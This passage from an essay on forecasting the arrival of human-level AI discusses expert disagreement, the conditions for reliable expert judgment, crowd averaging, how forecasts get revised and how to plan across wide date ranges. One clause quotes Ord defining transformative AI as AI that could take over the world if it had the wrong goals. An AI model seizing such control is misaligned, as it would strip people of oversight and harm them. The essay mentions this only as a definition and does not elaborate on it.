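Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone accepted the same evidence and definition. Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, argue that the debate over AI's future is mostly a philosophical one about history and technological change. They call people who expect AGI to transform society "transformationalists" and people who doubt it "skeptics", and divide each camp into strong and weak forms. Strong transformationalists, such as Ray Kurzweil, consider the transformation inevitable, while weak ones consider it likely. Weak skeptics make long-range forecasts but expect slower progress, while strong skeptics doubt that anyone can make useful ones.

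By this scheme, Kokotajlo and Legg, who give odds, are weak transformationalists. Brooks is mostly a weak skeptic, since he publishes dates that events can prove wrong. Deutsch fits less neatly, because he is sure that AGI will come one day but denies that anyone can foresee a discovery. We will eventually learn whether Brooks or Kokotajlo was closer, but no benchmark result will resolve Kokotajlo's disagreement with Deutsch about whether anyone can know the date in advance.

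Fisher and Severini identify three questions behind the debate and hold that none has a scientific answer. The first is whether intelligence can exist outside biology. Some philosophers doubt that it can, but Deutsch, Brooks and Hofstadter all accept that it can.

The positions also differ on how far ahead people can reasonably predict. Acemoglu, for example, limited an analysis of AI's economic effects to ten years. Differences in time horizon can look like disagreements about AI. An economist who predicts modest effects by 2034 may not contradict a futurist who predicts that AI will transform the world by 2060.

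Fisher and Severini's remaining question is whether technology will keep growing exponentially, grow steadily or stagnate. They describe this as a race between innovations and bottlenecks, and cite economists who found that research productivity may be halving about every 13 years. But they overstate how hard it is to study the question with evidence. For example, METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is an attempt to measure whether innovations are outpacing bottlenecks in one company, and more data could improve it.

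Predicting where a trend will flatten is much harder. Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil, fitted an S-shaped curve to the growth of internet use in the early 2000s and expected it to level off at about 72% of the population. Internet use in the United States has since passed 90%. Erdil faces the same difficulty in judging when limits on computing power will slow AI, and so does anyone who assumes that METR's time horizons will keep doubling until 2029.

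Fisher and Severini conclude that the burden of proof falls mainly on transformationalists, who have to be right on all three questions. This is a strong objection to anyone who calls AGI inevitable, but a weaker one to people who give probabilities. Suppose a forecaster is 95% sure that machines can be intelligent, 70% sure that past trends are a fair guide if so, and 50% sure that progress will then continue quickly enough for AGI by 2035. Multiplying these gives about a 33% chance of being right on all three, which is still large.

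People can also agree on the probability and still disagree about what to do. Two officials might both give human-level AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2030. One says nobody has shown it is coming and sees no reason to act. The other says a one-in-four chance of something so important calls for preparation now. They differ over how much evidence a government needs before it spends money, which depends on how bad it would be to prepare needlessly or to be caught unprepared.

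A forecast can also affect the outcome. Fisher and Severini point out that companies and states that believe AGI is inevitable have a strong reason to race for it, which makes it more likely. Belief in an early date can have the opposite effect if it persuades governments to slow development. Some of the earliest forecasts, including Christiano's, assume that nobody slows down.

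## What expert disagreement says about reliability

When well-informed people give dates for human-level AI that are decades apart, whether any of the dates can be relied on depends on how sure each person is of their own date.

### Narrow ranges and wide ranges

Suppose ten experts choose non-overlapping five-year periods, and each is 80% sure that human-level AI will arrive within their own. At most one expert can be right, so the group's success rate can't exceed 10%, and we know the group is overconfident without waiting for the outcome.

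Now suppose that each expert gives an 80% range that spans fifty years, and that the ranges start anywhere from 2028 to 2045. Every range includes the years from 2045 to 2078, so all ten experts could be right even though their central dates may be 17 years apart. Their disagreement here is not evidence of overconfidence.

Some forecasters are nearly certain of an early date, while others give wide ranges. *Broad timelines* (Ord, 2026) quotes Amodei's statement from early 2025 that AI amounting to a country of geniuses would almost certainly exist by 2030. Kokotajlo, who is known for predicting early dates, also had a median of 2030, for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's own forecast for "transformative AI" has a median of 2038 and an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. Ord uses the term for AI that could take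 over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

An older survey looks more like the overconfident case. Muehlhauser reports that in Müller and Bostrom's survey of the 100 most-cited living AI scientists, the median respondent gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2024 and a 90% chance by 2070, a range of 46 years. The dates respondents gave for a 50% chance had a standard deviation of 110 years. A few very late answers probably account for much of that, but some respondents must have been nearly certain of outcomes that others thought unlikely.

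Muehlhauser also quotes Katja Grace's modest conclusion that when predictions range over a century, many of them must be inaccurate, but their overall distribution may still be informative. For example, the experts could all have said that human-level AI was at least a century away, but they didn't.

Muehlhauser's conversations are more worrying than the spread of dates. He sometimes persuaded people to change part of their case, such as how much past failures should count, but this rarely changed the date they predicted. Forecasters may therefore not base their dates on the arguments they give, and he suspects that this could be true of his own forecasts too.

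### When expert judgment tends to be good

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent a career documenting errors of judgment, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein had studied the successes of firefighters and nurses. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) agree that experts' intuitions deserve trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to provide reliable cues, and the expert must have had enough practice to learn them. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some could detect a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. Stock pickers fail the first, because a share's price already reflects any public information that would predict it.

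Shanteau (1992) likewise argues in *Competence in experts* that competence depends on the task as well as the person. Kahneman and Klein report that Shanteau found real expertise among astronomers, test pilots and livestock judges, but poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. The table compares an easy forecasting task with forecasting human-level AI on some of the conditions Shanteau lists.

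| Condition for good judgment | Tomorrow's temperature | The date of human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt feedback | Within a day | None until it arrives |
| Repeated cases | Every day | One at most |
| Stable environment | The same physics every year | Methods, funding and computing power keep changing |
| Agreement about what to judge | A thermometer reading | Rival definitions |
| A problem that divides into parts | Yes | Partly |
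| Tolerance of some errors | Yes | Yes |

Weather forecasters do well, as the table suggests they should. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) found that their temperature and precipitation forecasts were highly accurate and agreed closely with one another. Accuracy depended much more on the task than on the forecaster. Armstrong and colleagues compared predicted dates for AI with Shanteau's list and found only one clearly favorable feature, that people expect some errors.

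Political forecasting is a closer comparison. Philip Tetlock's long study of experts found that they predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this failure to the task rather than the experts. They point out that the twentieth century would surely have been very different if the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but nobody can say how.

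AI is probably more predictable than that, because computing power and test scores have followed fairly regular trends. Muehlhauser cites a 2012 review by Mullins, the most thorough he knew of, which found that extending measured trends usually predicts technology better than expert judgment does. Armstrong and colleagues similarly recommend asking experts to build a simple model and using its forecast instead of the experts' overall impression. The AI Futures Project works this way, although many of its model's inputs still come from judgment and the model did not predict the recent acceleration.

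AI researchers can be experts in their field and still be poor at predicting when human-level AI will arrive. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise. An auditor, for example, may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. A researcher who runs experiments every week learns quickly which ideas tend to work, but gets no such practice at forecasting human-level AI. This may be why the experts' predicted dates in Armstrong and Sotala's collection looked so much like non-experts'.

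Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a doctor who predicted which patients would develop typhoid by feeling their tongues. His predictions kept coming true because he spread the disease by not washing his hands between patients. AI forecasters get prompt feedback mainly on benchmark scores, so they could become very good at predicting those without learning much about when a machine will be able to run an office.

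People who get different feedback may come to disagree more as they learn. *Experts learn to disagree* models learners who see results mostly for the options they choose, and finds that their opinions can diverge with experience. Brooks has spent decades watching robots struggle outside the laboratory, while engineers at AI companies see their models improve every few months. Each may have drawn the right conclusions about their own field and still be a poor guide to when AI will match the full range of human abilities.

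### What averaging can and can't fix

A group's average can be useful even when most of its members are wrong. Suppose three experts guess 2030, 2045 and 2090, and human-level AI arrives in 2035. Their average guess is 2055.

| Guess | Squared distance from 2035 | Squared distance from 2055 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25 | 625 |
| 2045 | 100 | 100 |
| 2090 | 3,025 | 1,225 |
| Average | 1,050 | 650 |

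The average guess is 20 years late, so its squared error is 400, which is exactly 1,050 − 650. This always works:

crowd's squared error = average squared error − spread

The squared error of the crowd's mean guess equals the members' average squared error minus the spread, which here is the average squared distance of the guesses from their mean. The spread can't be negative, so the crowd's squared error is never larger than the members' average. Scott Page, a social scientist, calls this the diversity prediction theorem. It also applies to probabilities, and using them avoids the problem of averaging years with "never".

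Even with this guarantee, the average can be less accurate than most of the experts, as in the example, where two of the three were closer. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, checked nearly 10,000 sets of forecasts by professional economists. The average beat every individual in less than 2% of the sets, and beat most individuals in less than 70%.

*The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) points out that more disagreement makes a crowd more accurate only if the members' average error stays the same, and it usually doesn't. If the third expert guesses 2150 instead of 2090, the spread rises from 650 to 2,850, but the average squared error rises from 1,050 to 4,450, so the crowd is 40 years off instead of 20. People sometimes overlook this condition when they read the formula, and *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) criticizes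 Page himself for arguing that large diversity implies a small error.

Reia and Fontanari found that the economists' average forecast tended to be less accurate when they disagreed more. This is some direct evidence that disagreement is a warning sign, at least for economic forecasts.

The formula also depends on squaring the errors. *Collective Error = Average Individual Error* stresses this in arguing that the formula gives no general reason to defer to a crowd. A planner might need a date within five years of the truth and not care how far off any other date is. Picking one of the three original experts at random would give this planner a one-in-three chance of success, while using the average, 2055, would give no chance.

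Averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares. Page breaks down the expected squared error of a crowd of *n* people as

bias² + variance/*n* + covariance × (*n* − 1)/*n*

The bias is how far off the forecasters are on average, and the covariance measures how much their remaining errors move together. Suppose that forecasters tend to be 20 years late, with a standard deviation of 30 years and no covariance. The average of three forecasts then has an expected squared error of 400 + 300, or 700, the square root of which is about 26 years. With 900 forecasts, the expected squared error is 400 + 1, and its square root is still about 20 years.

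Even a small correlation between people's errors makes most of a large crowd redundant. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that a thousand voters whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 are worth only about ten independent voters. The same arithmetic applies to averages, so at that correlation LEAP's 339 experts would also count as about ten. Nobody knows the real correlation, but forecasters who rely on the same evidence are unlikely to make independent errors. In the 2022 tournament, both the experts and the superforecasters gave low probabilities to all four AI results that later came true, so any average of their answers would also have been too low.

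### When a forecaster can foresee the next revision

Forecasters who can foresee a revision should make it immediately. More exactly, today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might give later, weighted by how likely each is. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) turns this into a test of calibration that uses only the sequence of revisions.

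This rule limits how much a skeptic can expect to change their estimate. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith (2023) points out that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. Someone who gives human-level AI a 5% chance by 2035 should therefore be at least 90% sure that they will never raise that to 50%. If they are less sure than that, they should raise their estimate now.

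A good forecaster shouldn't expect a forecast to rise or fall on average, but can still know which direction the next revision will probably take, because a likely small change in one direction can balance an unlikely large one in the other. Suppose a forecaster thinks human-level AI has a 10% chance of arriving in each year from 2027 to 2030, if it hasn't already arrived. The chance that it arrives by the end of 2030 is then 34%. If 2027 passes without it, which is 90% likely, the figure falls to 27%. If it arrives that year, the figure rises to 100%. The next revision will therefore probably be downward, but the average of the two possible figures, weighted by their chances, is still 34% (0.9 × 27% + 0.1 × 100%).

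The same forecaster's median is always between six and seven years away, so every uneventful year moves it one year later. Muehlhauser noticed a similar pattern in past predictions, whose median seemed to have moved later by about one year per calendar year. A sensible forecaster's median could move this way, but it becomes suspicious if many years of failure never lower the yearly chance. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi informative priors* describes one model that takes account of this. It calculates the chance of AGI by 2036 from yearly chances, each of which assumes no AGI so far.

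Revisions toward earlier dates need a different explanation, because the passage of time alone pushes dates later. Ord cites a graph in which the average Metaculus forecast went from about 50 years away to about 5 in five years. If the yearly chance of arrival is constant, a median wait of 50 years implies a 13% chance of arrival within ten years. Five years later, a median wait of 5 years implies a 50% chance of arrival by the same date. A well-calibrated forecaster should expect a rise that large at most about a quarter of the time (13/50). The rise is therefore evidence that the earlier forecasts were too late, but well short of proof.

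A group's average can also drift without any member making a mistake. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, notes that a consensus forecast can appear to use information badly even when each forecaster uses their part of it well. On a public site, the average may also change because different people answer each year.

Even if forecasters have been revising badly, it is hard to know which way to correct their forecasts. *Expectations Formation with Fat-tailed Processes* (2022) studied forecasts of companies' sales and found that forecasters reacted too little to moderate news and too much to large news. So a year of revisions toward earlier dates doesn't mean that the dates should be earlier still.

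Forecasts that swing back and forth can also show a fault. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) compares how much beliefs move with how much uncertainty they resolve. For a probability *p*, the uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), and a sound forecaster's squared revisions add up, on average, to the fall in uncertainty. Someone who starts at 20% has an uncertainty of 0.16. If they switch between 20% and 30% twenty times, their squared revisions add up to 0.20, more than the 0.16 they started with. The theory behind the test predicts such overreaction when the outcome is far off. Forecasters who switched to later dates during 2025 and returned to earlier ones in 2026 may have overreacted both times, but two changes are too few to tell.

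### Meeting an equally informed opponent

After a long debate, Kokotajlo still put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at over 50%, and Erdil put it at about 20%. Should either have moved closer to the other's estimate?

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they have equally good evidence and are equally likely to judge it correctly. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that you should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as your own. Otherwise you could side with yourself in every dispute, count each one as your peer's mistake, and conclude from the disagreements alone that you were the better judge.

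The equal weight view would put both Kokotajlo and Erdil at 35% or a little more. Elga denies that the view would force people to suspend judgment about nearly everything interesting, a worry that arises because well-informed friends disagree about so much. The worry is less serious for forecasts anyway, because a government can still act on a probability of 35%.

For arrival dates, the result depends on whether the two people average their dates or their probabilities. If one is nearly sure of 2028 to 2032 and the other of 2058 to 2062, averaging their dates gives a narrow range around 2045, which both consider very unlikely. Averaging their probabilities puts half on each period, which gives a much wider range. This also widens the range when the disagreement is milder. In the earlier example, two forecasts centered on 2035 and 2055 each had a standard deviation of 10 years, and the pooled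 forecast had one of about 14.

Whether disagreement should widen the range depends partly on how much evidence the forecasters share. If those two forecasters had independent evidence of equal quality, they could treat their dates as two measurements of the same thing, and combining them would give 2045 with a standard deviation of only about 7 years. The range should widen when people have read much the same evidence differently, because at least one of them has misread it and neither knows which. Most disagreements about AI dates seem closer to this case.

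In a critical discussion of the equal weight view, the philosopher Weatherson notes that it requires you to move toward a friend's opinion even after you have examined the friend's reasons and found them inadequate. Someone who has reasoned well would then have to move halfway toward a mistake. This objection is fair when one side can identify the other's error, but forecasters can rarely do that, and Muehlhauser's conversations suggest that correcting an error often wouldn't change the predicted date anyway.

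The view has technical problems too. Jehle and Fitelson, in *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?*, show that the most obvious ways of making it precise conflict with Bayes' rule. For instance, the result can depend on whether peers average their forecasts before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose Kokotajlo is at 50%, Erdil is at 20%, and both then see evidence four times as likely if an explosion is coming. They move to 80% and 50%, which average 65%. If they had averaged their forecasts first, to 35%, and then updated, they would have reached 68%. The difference is small, so this is more of a problem for an exact rule than for the advice to take a peer seriously.

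The view also seems to undermine itself, since a believer who meets an equally able critic of it would have to move halfway toward giving it up. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, accepts that this refutes a rule of giving ground on every subject. He proposes giving ground on most subjects but not on disagreement itself. Forecasters can accept that exception because it doesn't change how they should respond to disagreement about when AI will arrive.

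Few forecasters are exact peers. Staff at AI companies see unreleased models, and Brooks knows far more about robot hands than most of them do. Elga also applies his view to advisers who are better or worse judges than you, and says their opinions should get more or less weight accordingly.

Deferring to others can also lead readers to count the same opinions several times, if everyone publishes a forecast that already includes everyone else's. One commenter under Ord's essay deals with this in a way that seems sensible, by publishing probabilities close to what their own reasoning supports while keeping a slightly wider and later forecast that takes other people's views into account.

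### Planning for a wide range of dates

Disagreement among experts is no more a reason to expect a late date than an early one, because giving weight to opponents moves confident forecasters on both sides. Suppose that one forecaster gives human-level AI a 90% chance by 2035, another gives it 2%, and neither is more likely to be right. If each gives the other's forecast as much weight as their own, both end up at 46%. The skeptic moves up 44 points, and the enthusiast moves down by the same amount.

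A forecaster whose median is 2100 can widen their range in both directions, but one whose median is 2029 can widen it almost only toward later dates, and their median will usually move later too. Even then, their wider forecast may leave a substantial chance that human-level AI arrives within a few years.

Wide forecast ranges don't justify delaying preparation either. Ord warns officials against choosing whichever credible date suits them. A mayor told that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as if it won't erupt just because experts consider that outcome credible too. Ord also warns against waiting for the uncertainty to clear, since it probably won't until the events are happening, when only blunt and hasty measures will be left.

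A planner often doesn't need to settle the date at all. If preparing costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* should human-level AI arrive before a certain year, preparing is worthwhile when

probability of arrival by that year > *C*/*L*

A measure that costs $1 billion and would prevent $10 billion in losses is worth taking if the probability of those losses is above 10%. Officials who put the probability at 20% and officials who put it at 50% should both approve the measure, so they don't need to settle their disagreement first. Someone who puts it at 5% should reject the measure, so their disagreement with the others is worth spending time on.

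A single date can also hide how different the possible futures are. Ord calculates that Kokotajlo's published forecast at the time gave transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later still. Planning only for the most likely term would ignore almost two-thirds of the probability. If transformative AI doesn't arrive until 2035, different companies may be leading, China's chip industry may be stronger, and the public may be angry about unemployment. Plans that rely on today's politicians and companies may be useless by then.

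Slow projects can still be worth starting. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have much effect, and that transformative AI has a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time. That risk lowers the book's expected value by only about a fifth. The same reasoning applies to training researchers or founding an institute. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for the chance that AI arrives first.

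The commenter who publishes unpooled probabilities thinks most people working on AI risk should concentrate on early dates anyway, because early arrival leaves less time to prepare, so each person's work may matter more, and because it is easier to plan for a world that resembles today's. The commenter also expects work aimed at early dates to be more useful if AI comes late than work aimed at late dates would be if AI comes early. Ord agrees that governments should do more to prepare for early arrival, but suspects that specialists may already be focusing on it too much.

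Their disagreement is about how to divide the effort, and a government can do some of both. It can start now on anything that would take years to build, such as a trained inspectorate, and draft emergency powers it may never use. For expensive steps it could take quickly, it can decide in advance what would trigger them, such as AI agents meeting an employer's standard on a full range of office tasks. Officials would then have to act when that happened, even if the experts still disagreed about when human-level AI would arrive.
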